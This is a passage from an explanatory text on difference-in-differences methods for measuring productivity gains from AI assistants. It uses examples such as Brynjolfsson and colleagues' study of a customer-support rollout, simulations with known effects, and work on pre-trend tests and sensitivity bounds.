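The comparison group is people who never get access. If there are none, the researcher uses the last cohort to gain access instead and drops the data from the date that cohort gains access. In the original example this means dropping period 3, which again leaves only the effect of 1. The estimator assumes no anticipation and parallel trends across all cohorts and periods. Using only the last cohort also wastes information when several others are still waiting for access.

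### Imputation

The estimator of Borusyak and colleagues predicts how each person would have performed without the tool:

1. Using only observations without access, estimate the constants αᵢ and βₜ.
2. For each observation with access, add the two constants to predict the unaided score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.
4. Average the differences, using whatever weights suit the question.

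With the never-access cohort included, every predicted score in the example is 0, and the estimated effects are 1, 3 and 1. Without that cohort, the researcher cannot estimate the constant for period 3, because everyone else has the assistant by then.

This method's comparison group is everyone who never gets access or is still waiting. Using this whole group and all the periods before access makes the estimates more precise. Borusyak and colleagues prove that no other linear unbiased estimator is more precise if the noise has equal variance and is uncorrelated between observations. Trainees' scores are unlikely to meet that condition, since one bad week often follows another, but in simulations the method was generally still more precise when the noise was correlated in this way.

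They applied the imputation method to the 2008 US tax rebates. The week in which a household received its money depended on the second-to-last digit of a Social Security number, so the timing was close to random and there was good reason to expect parallel trends. This did not prevent bad weights in an earlier analysis, which used one coefficient for each four-week block and so gave too much weight to the first weeks, when people spent the most. That analysis estimated extra spending on groceries and similar goods in the first month at about $48 per household, while imputation gave about $31. The confidence intervals from the interaction-weighted estimator were 2 to 3.5 times as wide as those from imputation.

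This precision requires parallel trends to hold throughout the period before access. Suppose trainees at one site miss their induction and succeed 10% of the time in week 1, then 30% in weeks 2 and 3. They get an assistant in week 4 and succeed 40% of the time. Trainees at a second site succeed 30% of the time in all four weeks without it. If the first site would have stayed at 30% without the assistant, the true uplift is 10 points. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method uses week 3 as the baseline and correctly estimates 10 points. Imputation uses the average of the three earlier weeks, 23.3%, and estimates 16.7 points. The 2018 version of the interaction-weighted estimator uses week 1 and estimates 30 points, although later versions usually use the last period before access.

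Novices' first weeks are often unusual, so the last period before access is usually the safest baseline. This doesn't hold if people got the assistant because they had just had a bad week.

### When nobody is left waiting

*Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) notes that the pool of people still waiting for access may shrink as a rollout proceeds. Estimates for later periods then depend on fewer people, who may be unusual because they are last. Once everyone has access, there is no valid comparison group.

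Borusyak and colleagues prove that when every group eventually gets access, researchers cannot estimate average effects beyond the gap between the first and last start dates without further assumptions about the effects. If the first site starts in January and the last in April, monthly data can reveal effects for at most the first three months of access, even if data collection continues for another year. An ordinary event-study regression may still produce estimates for later months, but they depend on the assumption that all cohorts respond alike.

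The data still identify the difference between the effects on the two cohorts. In period 3 of the original example, the early cohort scores 3 and the late one scores 1, and the two were level in period 1. Under parallel trends, the assistant's effect must therefore be two points larger for the early cohort. But the data cannot distinguish effects of 3 and 1 from effects of 2 and 0 plus a general improvement of one point.

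A researcher who wants to know whether uplift lasts through six months of training needs some trainees to go without the assistant for that long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study, for example, included agents who never received AI assistance.

### A simulation with known effects

The true effect is unknown in real data, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of estimator matters. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated 5,000 software teams over 52 weeks. AI tools were adopted by 3,490 teams in week 16, 24 or 32, and 1,510 never adopted them. Alenezi also simulated each adopting team without AI, using the same random draws, so the difference between the two runs is the true effect on that team.

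In the simulation, AI increased both outcomes, the percentage of software releases that fail (the change failure rate) and the logarithm of how often teams released software.

| | Effect on failure rate (points) | Error | Effect on log release frequency | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 | | 0.194 | |
| Before and after, adopters only | 4.53 | +0.39 | 0.197 | +0.003 |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 | −0.32 | 0.164 | −0.030 |
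| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 | +0.19 | 0.194 | 0.000 |

In Alenezi's comparison, two-way fixed effects underestimated the effect on the failure rate by 8% and the effect on release frequency by 16%, and its 95% confidence intervals excluded the true effect for both. The before-and-after comparison overestimated the effect on the failure rate by 9%, because defects were becoming more common in all teams. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method gave the closest estimates for both outcomes. Its interval for the effect on the failure rate, 4.07 to 4.63 points, included the true effect but was almost twice as wide as the interval from two-way fixed effects. Alenezi did not test the interaction-weighted or imputation estimators.

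These errors are far smaller than in the three-period example, probably because 30% of the teams never adopted AI, which gave the regression many valid comparisons. It probably also helped that the effects levelled off about three months after adoption. Errors could be much larger in a fast rollout that reached everyone while the effects were still growing.

In the simulation, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method detected the effect on failures 89% of the time with 48 teams. Detecting a difference in that effect between more and less capable teams required many more teams. The detection rate was 61% with 192 teams and 91% with 384, even with perfect measurement and known adoption dates.

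### Correct weights do not correct the timing

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* treats staggered access and violations of parallel trends as separate problems. The newer estimators solve only the first. On average, a group-time estimate equals

ATT(g, t) + ( E[Yₜ(0) − Yₛ(0) | G = g] − E[Yₜ(0) − Yₛ(0) | comparison group] )

The bracketed term is the difference between how much the cohort would have improved without the tool and how much its comparison group would have. Reweighting the cohorts does not remove this difference, but randomising the rollout order would make it zero on average.

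In the learning-curve example from the previous section, plain difference-in-differences estimated an effect of −10 points for an assistant whose true effect was zero. When two groups are each measured twice, as they are there, the group-time, interaction-weighted and imputation estimators all reduce to the same calculation, so they also give −10.

Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to increases in US state minimum wages between 2001 and 2007. Their results suggested that the increases reduced teenage employment, while a two-way fixed effects regression with separate year effects for each region had found no such reduction. But when they tested the years before the increases, they found evidence against parallel trends, even among places with similar characteristics, and they advise caution about the result.

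Alenezi assumed in the simulation that adoption dates were unrelated to teams' unobserved traits. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method performed well in the simulation, but that result depends on this assumption. Alenezi acknowledges that in practice, more capable or better-resourced teams may adopt AI earlier.

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) first compared households that had started using ChatGPT with households that started later. Between 20 and 30 weeks after starting, weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo were down by about 39% of their earlier average. But households choose when to start, perhaps because their need for information is changing, and this could bias the comparison. The researchers therefore also studied a change whose date households did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts.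 They compared existing users who gained the feature that day with people who had been using Google's Gemini, and found no detectable overall change in conventional searches. The two results are not directly comparable, because starting to use ChatGPT is a bigger change than gaining one feature.

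## A customer-support rollout examined in detail

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer-support agents, already cited several times, raises most of the problems described so far because it follows a staggered rollout among workers who were often new to the job. The final version was published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, but most of the agents who got the assistant did so between November 2020 and February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. The assistant ran on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to what current models would do. One advantage of the early date is that agents without the assistant could not easily turn to another chatbot.

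The records cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents between September 2019 and June 2021. Of these agents, 1,636 appear in the data with access to the assistant, and 3,517 never got it.

### The job and the order of access

The agents answered technical questions over online chat for small American businesses that used the company's software. Most worked in the Philippines, and many worked for subcontractors. A typical chat took 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The company sent each chat to whoever was free, so there is little reason to think agents with the assistant got easier customers.

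The assistant showed agents suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents could ignore the suggestions and on average followed 38% of them, so the estimates measure the effect of having access to the assistant rather than of following its suggestions.

Start dates were partly accidental because there were only two trainers and the budget was capped. An agent might wait an extra month because a session was full or was held at the wrong hour for her time zone. But managers chose which agents to send and when, and they may have taken performance into account.

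### From a gap of 0.8 to an estimate of 0.30

The main outcome is the number of customer problems an agent resolves per hour, which combines chats per hour with the share of chats resolved. Before access, future users handled about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them, or roughly 2.0 an hour. The estimated benefit shrinks as the comparison improves:

| Comparison | Difference in resolutions per hour |
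|---|---|
| Agents with access, minus agents who never got it | 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8 |
| Agents who got access, after minus before | 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 |
| Difference-in-differences with controls for month and location | 0.47 |
| The same, with a constant for each agent | 0.37 |
| The same, with a constant for each month of experience | 0.30 |

The estimate of 0.47 still depends on which agents are in the data at each point. About 300 of the agents with access had it from their first month in the records, so they count towards the average after access but not the average before it. If they were unusually good, the estimate would overstate the assistant's effect.

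Adding a constant for each agent removes this problem by comparing agents with themselves, and the estimate falls to 0.37. Some of the fall may be due to the loss of about 900 monthly records at this step, probably from agents with only one usable month, who cannot be compared with themselves.

The last step corrects for ordinary learning and lowers the estimate by 0.07, or almost a fifth. The correction assumes that agents with and without the assistant would have learned at the same rate. This may not hold, because agents who never got access handled an average of 83 chats a month, compared with 147 for future users before they got it, so a month on the job gave them less practice. If they learned more slowly as a result, the correction would be too small. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues plotted performance by experience for agents who got the assistant in their fifth month. Until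 then, these agents had improved at the same rate as agents who never got it.

The final estimate, 0.30, is 15% of the average before access, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.37. The interval widens to about 0.20 to 0.40 if we allow for agents in the same location having good and bad months together. In their 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave the average gain as 14%, which many people still quote. The estimate was also 0.30 then, but they divided it by a higher average that included months with the assistant.

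The 15% estimate also uses data on only 2,163 of the 5,172 agents in the abstract, because subcontractors did not consistently record whether chats were resolved. Chats per hour are available for more agents, and the regression for that outcome, which uses 3,633 of them, also shows a gain of about 15%. This makes it less likely that the missing records explain the result.

### Faster work and a sudden change

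Most of the gain came from speed. The average chat fell by 3.7 minutes from a baseline of 43 minutes, and agents handled more chats at once. The share of chats resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction did not change. The assistant mainly helped agents do work they could already do, but faster. That is valuable to an employer, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI lets a novice complete a task they otherwise could not.

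The timing of the change supports a causal interpretation. Resolutions per hour jumped in the first month of access, rose slightly in the second and then stayed level. Chat length shows the same pattern. The estimates for the periods before access are all within a minute of zero, and chats become about four minutes shorter as soon as access begins. Gradual learning would be unlikely to produce such a sudden drop, but a simultaneous change in an agent's duties could.

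The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with four newer estimators designed for staggered rollouts and described the results as similar. All four are positive and statistically significant, but they differ a good deal:

| Estimator | Effect on resolutions per hour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.36 |
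| de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.71 |

The estimates range from 11% to 29% of the average before access, with the headline figure of 15% towards the lower end. Two of the intervals lie entirely above the one from two-way fixed effects, so the spread is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The estimators weight agents and months differently, and some can use less of the data because so many agents leave.

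Other analytical choices affect the estimate less. Weighting each agent's month by the number of chats handled lowers the estimate from 0.30 to 0.25, which suggests that the busiest agents gained less. An earlier draft repeated the analysis with the logarithm of resolutions per hour and found a similar effect, so the result does not depend on assuming parallel trends in absolute numbers. Agents who started early, midway and late in the rollout also had similar gains in their first month.

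### Novices and weaker agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared agents in two ways. They ranked agents within each employer by speed, share of chats resolved and customer satisfaction over three months, and divided them into fifths. Separately, they grouped agents by how long they had been in the job when they got the assistant. The company considered agents to be in training for their first two months and very experienced after six.

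| Recent performance | Effect on resolutions per hour | Time in the job at access | Effect on resolutions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.53 | Under 1 month | 0.71 |
| Second fifth | 0.32 | 1–2 months | 0.39 |
| Middle fifth | 0.30 | 3–6 months | 0.36 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.26 | 7–12 months | 0.34 |
| Highest fifth | 0.02 | Over 12 months | 0.03 |

The gain for less skilled and less experienced agents is given as 30% in the paper's introduction, while the detailed results show 36% for the lowest fifth. The best agents resolved no more problems per hour with the assistant, and the quality of their work fell slightly. One possible reason is that the assistant was trained largely on the work of top performers, so they had little to learn from it and may have accepted its adequate replies instead of writing better ones.

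The estimates by time in the job are less reliable than they look. The regression behind them has a constant for each agent and each calendar month, but none for months of experience, so unlike the main estimate, it does not remove the effect of ordinary learning. It controls instead for each agent's skill group at the time of access, but that group never changes, so the agent's constant already accounts for it. Agents who never got the assistant have no such group, so they drop out of the regression.

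This matters most for the newest agents, who learn fastest. Agents without the assistant went from about 1.8 resolutions an hour when they started to about 2.5 after eight to ten months, a gain of roughly 0.08 a month. At that pace, an agent would improve by about 0.24 between her first month and the average of the next five. The constants for calendar months remove only as much of this gain as the other agents were making at the same time. Some of the 0.71 is therefore probably learning that would have happened without the assistant. These agents had also spent very little time in the job before getting access, so their starting point is uncertain.

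In the study's best-known result, agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months in the job, while agents without it took eight to ten months. After five months, those with the assistant were resolving more than three an hour. But these averages include only agents still in the job at each point, so they can rise because weaker agents leave as well as because people improve.

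Agents who got the assistant in their fifth month provide better evidence. They had been improving at the same pace as agents without it, and then began to improve faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve, because agents may only have been following the assistant's suggestions. The researchers used software outages to test whether agents had also learned something lasting.

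### Did managers choose agents who would have improved anyway?

Agents who later got the assistant were already outperforming the others, but a constant advantage does not bias the estimate. The estimate would be too high if managers chose agents who were about to improve for some other reason, such as a move to better shifts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when the first member of an agent's team got the assistant as an instrument for the agent's own access. A manager may pick promising agents within a team, but the date the team started using the assistant depended more on training schedules and time zones. Once a team had started, the chance that a member had access rose by 31 percentage points.

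Dividing the change in the whole team's performance by the change in access, as in the earlier calculation of the use effect, gives 0.55 resolutions an hour (95% confidence interval about 0.37 to 0.73). Since the change in access was 0.31, this implies that the average team member improved by roughly 0.17 resolutions an hour. If managers' choices had inflated the original estimate of 0.30, the new estimate should have been lower, but it is much higher.

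This makes it less likely that favouritism explains the benefit. The estimate of 0.55 could still be wrong, because the method attributes any change after a team's start date to the agents who got access. If the average member of the team also improved by 0.05 because colleagues passed on tips or the manager paid more attention, dividing by 0.31 would turn this into an error of 0.16. The agents worked individually, which limits how much they could affect one another, but they shared a manager who coached them every week.

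The individual outcomes are another reason for caution. The effects on chat length and chats per hour are almost the same as before, but the share of chats resolved rises by 7.4 percentage points instead of 1.3. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the larger overall effect to this increase, but they do not explain why the estimated improvement in the resolution rate is so much larger with this method. The assistant may have especially helped the agents whose access depended on their team's date, or something else may have improved in those teams at about the same time. The team data are also incomplete, and all agents with no recorded team were put into a single "missing" team.

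### Low scores that would have recovered anyway

The second doubt is about who benefits. An agent's recent results depend partly on luck, such as a run of difficult customers, so unusually low scores tend to rise afterwards and unusually high ones tend to fall, even if nothing changes (regression to the mean).

Suppose two agents both resolve 2.0 problems an hour in the long run. Over a few months, the first does worse than usual and averages 1.8, while the second does better and averages 2.2. A researcher uses these scores to put the first in the low-skill group and the second in the high-skill group. Both then get an assistant that has no effect, and they return to 2.0. The assistant appears to raise the first agent's rate by 0.2 and lower the second's by 0.2. These errors cancel in the overall average but create a false difference between the groups in the assistant's estimated effect.

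The study's results look worryingly similar to this pattern. If the assistant helped everyone by 0.30, and luck raised the estimate for the lowest fifth by 0.25 and lowered the estimate for the highest fifth by the same amount, the estimates would be 0.55 and 0.05. The study's figures are 0.53 and 0.02, with the three middle groups close to 0.30.

The analysis reduces the problem in two ways. It averages performance over three months, which evens out some of the luck, and it includes earlier months in each agent's starting point as well as those used for the ranking. The paper does not report how much agents' scores vary by chance, so it is unclear whether the remaining error could be as large as 0.25.

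Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply with a graph of average performance before and after access for the top, middle and bottom thirds. Regression to the mean should have made the top third decline and the bottom third improve. Instead, all three groups improved steadily, and the researchers found no strong evidence of regression to the mean.

The graph makes it unlikely that regression to the mean explains the whole result, but a smaller regression effect could be present without showing. Agents were still learning, so the top third could lose 0.1 because their earlier good luck did not last, gain 0.2 from experience and still appear to improve. A narrowing gap between the groups would not have proved regression to the mean either, because an assistant that helped weaker agents most would also narrow it.

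A more direct check would apply the same ranking to agents who were still waiting for access. If the lowest fifth of them improved by 0.15 over the following months without the assistant, the estimate for the lowest fifth with access would fall from 0.53 to 0.38. The published regression does not make this comparison, because it ranks agents only when they get the assistant and compares every group with the same pool of agents without it.

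The results by time in the job avoid this problem, since a start date does not depend on luck with customers. But they do not correct for learning, which also exaggerates the benefit to novices. Agreement between the two sets of results is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that novices benefited more. Randomised experiments provide better evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite trials in writing, programming, law and consulting in which weaker participants gained most, and Cruces and colleagues' experiment in Argentina found larger gains among less educated adults. Novices in the support centre probably did benefit more, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

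### Who stayed in the job

Turnover in support centres is high, and the assistant may have changed who left. About 25% of agents with less than six months' experience left in a given month, and access to the assistant was associated with a rate around 10 percentage points lower. Agents with more than a year's experience showed no clear difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat this result more cautiously than the effect on productivity. An agent leaves only once, so they compared different agents with equal experience rather than the same agent with and without the assistant. They also left out the months before future users got access. An agent who gets the assistant in her sixth month cannot have left in her third, so including those months would have made agents without the assistant seem too likely to stay. The estimate could still be biased, because the company may have given scarce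 places to agents it expected to keep.

If the assistant did lead more agents to stay, it also changed whose performance the researchers could measure. Comparing each agent's performance over time removes fixed differences between those who stay and those who leave, but not differences in how fast the two groups improve.

Suppose each group starts with equal numbers of fast learners, who would improve by 0.4 without help, and slow learners, who would not improve without it. In the group without the assistant, half the slow learners leave, so the average improvement among those who remain is 0.4 × ⅔, or about 0.27. In the group with the assistant, everyone stays, and the average improvement is 0.5, made up of 0.2 that would have happened without help and 0.3 from the assistant. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.27 = 0.23, which is below the true 0.3 because the assistant kept slow learners from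 leaving. If it had mainly kept fast learners from leaving, the estimate would have been too high.

The data only partly show which of these happened. Access was associated with departure rates 5 to 9 percentage points lower in every skill group, with no clear pattern from weakest to strongest. This suggests that the mix of skill levels did not change much. But the groups reflect how well agents were performing rather than how quickly they were improving, which matters more here.

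Departures also limit how long researchers can follow the effect. When an agent with the assistant left, the company gave their place to someone new, so the group with access kept changing. Few agents remained in the data more than five months after getting the assistant, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues ended their experience curves there. The apparently stable gain over those five months comes from a shrinking group of agents who stayed.

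### A randomised pilot without its control group

The company ran a small randomised trial in August 2020, before the main rollout. About 50 agents took part, and roughly half got the assistant. Such a trial could have provided an independent check on the estimate of 0.30.

The researchers had no record of which agents were in the control group. They could identify 22 agents who got the assistant, because nobody else had it that month, and compared them with all the agents who did not yet have access. The estimated effect was 0.20 resolutions an hour, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.37. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, as in the main analysis. Chats per hour rose by only 0.11, which was less than a third of the main estimate and not statistically significant.

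Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these results as similar to their main findings, and the interval does include 0.30. But the comparison loses the main benefit of randomisation. The lottery made the 22 winners similar, on average, to the 25 or so agents who lost, but not to the thousands who never entered. If managers had nominated 50 especially keen agents for the pilot, the winners would have been as keen as the losers but keener than everyone else. The analysis is therefore another difference-in-differences study, which still relies on parallel trends and has far fewer people with access.

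Even with complete records, the pilot would have been too small to support many firm conclusions. The standard error of the estimate is 0.085 when the comparison group is very large, but it would have been about 0.12 with a control group of only 25 agents and similar variation among them. An effect of 0.20 would then not have been statistically significant. A list of the losing agents would still have been useful, because it would have allowed one comparison that did not depend on how managers chose people or how fast different agents were learning.

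## When the timing of access depends on performance

Managers at the support centre chose which agents to train first, as someone does in most workplaces. This choice biases difference-in-differences if start dates are related to how people's performance would have changed without the assistant. Choosing the best agents does not in itself cause bias, because a constant advantage cancels out. A researcher therefore needs to know why people got the assistant when they did.

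| Reason for the timing | Likely error in the estimated benefit |
|---|---|
| Able people go first | Too low if they have less left to learn, too high if they learn faster |
| People adopt when they expect to gain | Right for adopters if everyone would have improved equally unaided, but too high for everyone else |
| Access follows a bad spell | Too high |
| Access arrives with training or new targets | Usually too high |
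| People put off work until the tool arrives | Too high |

Able trainees may already be close to their best possible performance. They might improve unaided from 60% to 65% while weaker trainees improve from 30% to 45%. An assistant that adds 10 points would then take the able group to 75%, and the estimate would be (75 − 60) − (45 − 30) = 0. But if able trainees learn faster, they might improve unaided from 60% to 75% while the others improve from 30% to 40%. A useless assistant would then appear to add 5 points.

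People who can choose tend to adopt a tool when they expect it to help. Suppose half of a group would gain 20 points from an assistant, the other half would gain nothing, and everyone would improve equally without it. If only the first half adopt it, comparing the two halves' improvement gives an estimate of 20 points, which is right for the adopters but twice the average for the whole group. The estimate can be wrong even for adopters if their work is about to change. It would be too high for a developer who adopts AI at the start of a large project, and too low for one who adopts it before an unusually hard task.

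Access to a tool may also begin at the same time as another change that affects performance. If a site introduces an assistant and a new course in the same month, and the course adds 6 points and the assistant 4, the assistant's estimated effect is 10 points. A new target can also raise output, as can a safety clearance that lets a laboratory trainee attempt more of the work. Researchers cannot detect this problem in earlier data, because both changes begin together. The best remedy is a comparison group that got the course, target or clearance without the assistant.

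When people postpone work until they have a tool, the estimate can count that work twice. A developer who normally finishes 20 tasks a month might postpone 4 of them until she gets the tool, finishing 16 in one month and 24 in the next. Difference-in-differences then shows a gain of 8 tasks, although she only moved 4 and the tool did not help her. Leaving out the months just before and just after access would remove the error.

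People can also start using AI before their recorded start date, which raises the baseline and makes the estimate too low. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, 87 of the 451 developers who adopted AI had submitted a code change labelled as AI-made before the tool logs first recorded them using it.

### A bad month before access

Suppose an agent who normally resolves 2.0 problems an hour has a bad month and falls to 1.7. Her manager gives her an assistant, and the next month she is back to 2.0, as she would have been without it. Agents still waiting for the assistant resolve 2.0 an hour throughout, so the estimate is

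(2.0 − 1.7) − (2.0 − 2.0) = 0.3

The assistant's true effect is zero. If the manager had instead given it to her as a reward for an unusually good month, when her output was 2.3, the assistant would have appeared to lower her output by 0.3.

Economists call such a fall an Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who in 1978 described how people's earnings tended to drop shortly before they joined job-training programmes. The later recovery can be regression to the mean, as in the support-centre study. In that study, luck affected only how the researchers grouped agents by skill, so the errors cancelled in the overall average. Here the errors add up, because people get access after a low score and most of them are likely to recover anyway.

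If the dip was temporary and the records go back far enough, the researcher can use the months before it as the baseline, which gives the right answer of 2.0 − 2.0 = 0. Averaging the last three months (2.0, 2.0 and 1.7) gives a baseline of 1.9 and leaves an error of 0.1. But if the agent had moved to harder customers and would have stayed at 1.7, the assistant added 0.3, and a baseline of 2.0 would hide that benefit. The researcher therefore has to find out why output fell before choosing a baseline.

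Another option is to compare her with agents who also fell to 1.7 but did not get the assistant. If they recover to 2.0 as well, the estimate is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. This comparison can be wrong when the two groups have different long-run levels. An agent who always resolves 1.7 an hour would stay there with a useless assistant. If she were matched to a colleague without the assistant who usually resolves 2.0 but was having a bad month, the colleague would recover and the assistant would appear to do harm. Matching people on several months of past performance makes this mistake less likely.

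### Which reasons for access allow parallel trends

Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out which ways of choosing people are compatible with parallel trends. Their general result concerns the information behind the choice, such as a manager's knowledge of past scores. Parallel trends holds for every rule based on that information exactly when the information does not predict how much people would improve unaided. Writing ω for the information, the condition is

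E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | ω] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0)]

Parallel trends might still hold by coincidence under a particular rule if this condition fails. But researchers can't count on that, because they rarely know exactly how managers chose.

| What the choice depends on | What parallel trends requires |
|---|---|
| Anything, including future performance | Everyone's unaided performance changes by the same amount |
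| Past performance, including luck | Good and bad spells last, so the best forecast for each person is their current performance plus the average change |
| Gains and costs that people correctly foresee | People with large and small gains or costs would improve equally unaided |
| Fixed traits, such as ability | People with different traits would improve equally unaided, on average |

Novices almost certainly don't meet the requirement for unrestricted choice, because they do not all improve by the same amount. A researcher can check this in the comparison group. The requirement for choice based on fixed traits is weaker, because it allows individual ups and downs that average out, but it is still not met if able trainees learn faster. Choice based on past performance is a problem whenever a bad month is partly bad luck.

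In that case, the size of the bias depends on how long good and bad spells last. Let ρ be the share of a person's difference from the average that remains in the next period. If access does not also depend on later events, Ghanem and colleagues show that the bias is

(ρ − 1) × (the gap between the groups before access)

The agent's gap before access was 1.7 − 2.0 = −0.3. If none of it would have lasted, ρ is 0 and the bias is +0.3. If half would have lasted, the bias is +0.15, and if all of it would have lasted, there is no bias. The formula simplifies by applying a single ρ to the whole gap, although any part due to ability would last longer than any part due to luck.

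Ghanem and colleagues apply the formula to the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme from the 1970s that was run as a randomised experiment. In the experiment, the programme raised yearly earnings by $1,794. They then used difference-in-differences to compare the trainees with 15,992 people from outside the experiment, and estimated a gain of $3,621, about twice the experimental result.

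Before the programme, the trainees earned $12,119 a year less than the comparison group. Ghanem and colleagues estimated that 60% to 70% of such a gap would remain at the final measurement three years later. The formula then predicts an estimate that is too high by roughly $3,700 to $4,800. If selection on unpredictable changes in earnings was as strong as in the earlier data, the predicted error falls to between $1,600 and $2,800, a range that includes the actual error of $1,827. Adjusting for characteristics such as age and education halved the earnings gap and cut the error to $642. Researchers studying a rollout should therefore look for a comparison group that starts at a similar level, even though difference-in-differences does not formally require one.

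The same reasoning applies when a training provider chooses whole sites. One trainee's bad luck has little effect on a site's average, so low site averages are more likely to reflect lasting problems. In the Medicaid data described earlier, county death rates persisted almost fully from year to year. Ghanem and colleagues found that even a large gap between the groups implied relatively little bias from this source. A site's average may still dip temporarily if something affects everyone there, such as broken equipment.

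### Pre-trend tests

Researchers usually check whether the groups were already diverging before access. This pre-trend test typically examines whether any event-study estimate from before access differs significantly from zero. In the example of the bad month, if the month before access was the baseline, the estimates for all earlier months would be 0.3. The estimates after access would also be 0.3, which would show that output had only returned to its usual level.

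A test can also pass because the data are noisy. Suppose that each month, future users of an assistant improve by 0.10 resolutions an hour more than the comparison group, and that a researcher can test only one earlier month, with a standard error of 0.08. The test would miss this drift about three times in four. By the third month of access, the drift alone would produce an apparent benefit of 0.30 resolutions an hour.

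In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) shows that pre-trend tests in published research often have this weakness. For 12 papers from leading economics journals, he calculated how large a steady drift their tests could detect. A drift that a test would detect 80% of the time often caused an error about as large as the paper's estimated effect, and sometimes larger. In the worst case, a drift that the test would detect half the time caused an error larger than the estimated effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

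Roth also found that the bias is often worse in samples that pass the test. The estimates before and after access are measured against the same baseline month. If future users are improving faster than the comparison group, their earlier months should look worse than the baseline. But if they happen to do badly in the baseline month, that gap shrinks and the sample is more likely to pass. The low baseline also makes the estimates after access too high. In the most affected paper, keeping only the samples that passed roughly doubled the bias in the first period after access.

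These calculations assume a steady drift, but Roth points out that the shape of the drift matters. A difference that shrinks over time is easier to detect before access begins and biases the estimate less afterwards. This applies when groups differ mainly because one is earlier on a learning curve that is levelling off. If the difference grows instead, as when two groups both score zero on a very hard task until one starts to succeed, it is harder to detect beforehand and biases the estimate more.

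The job-training example passed its pre-trend test. Between 1974 and 1975, the trainees' earnings fell by $198 relative to the comparison group's, which was not statistically significant (standard error $280). If this decline had continued at the same rate for the three years to 1978, the estimate would have been about $600 too low, but it was $1,827 too high. Even the fastest relative rise within the 95% confidence interval, about $350 a year, would explain only about $1,050 of that error.

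More data would not always help. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2026) show in *When Should Pre-trends Be Parallel?* that earlier trends can be uninformative about later ones unless the researcher can rule out some of the ways people might have been selected. For example, if managers respond only to last month's scores, two years of parallel performance before that month would not reveal the problem. Roth recommends checking in advance what size of drift a test could detect, and using knowledge of the setting to judge which violations of parallel trends are likely.

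### How large a violation would change the answer

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, offer an alternative to a test that simply passes or fails. The researcher assumes that the groups may diverge after access, but limits how much by looking at how they diverged before it. In the version that *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) describes as a leading one, the later divergence can be at most M times the largest earlier one. Writing d for the largest earlier divergence, the range for the first period after access is

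estimate − M × d ≤ effect ≤ estimate + M × d

Suppose the estimate is 0.30 and the largest earlier divergence is 0.10. Ignoring sampling error, the possible effects are:

| M | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends holds exactly) | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.60 |

The true effect could be zero only if the groups diverged at least three times as much after access as they ever had before. The limit applies to each change from one period to the next, so the range widens over time. If M = 1 and the estimate stays at 0.30, the range in the second period is 0.10 to 0.50.

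Sampling error makes the ranges wider. Researchers often report the breakdown value, the largest M at which the 95% confidence interval still excludes zero. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which uses data from Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for comments per day and 0.50 for people commenting per day. A later divergence only about a third as large as the biggest earlier one would therefore make the effect on comments statistically insignificant.

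*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* notes an advantage of this method: its confidence intervals tend to be wider when the earlier trends are uncertain, whereas that uncertainty makes a conventional test easier to pass. In the example of the bad month, the agent's output fell by 0.3 relative to the comparison group before access, so with M = 1 the method would give the false estimate of 0.3 a range of 0 to 0.6, a warning that access may have had no effect.

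The choice of M is a judgement that no calculation can settle. If differences in learning are fading, M = 1 may be cautious enough. If the assistant arrived with a new course or target, the earlier data are a poor guide to how far the groups would have diverged without it, and even M = 3 might be too low. One chaotic induction week, however, could make every range too wide to be useful. *Beyond Pretrends* extends the method so that researchers can give some earlier periods more weight than others, although they would need to justify the weights before seeing the results.

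### Cursor in open-source projects

Voluntary adoption raises most of these problems at once. He et al. compared 806 projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with 1,380 others, and tried to deal with these problems by matching. For each month, they estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor from its age and past activity, including a separate record for each of the previous six months. They then matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar estimated chance and used the same main programming language. The monthly history helps to distinguish a growing project from a shrinking one that was equally active the month before.

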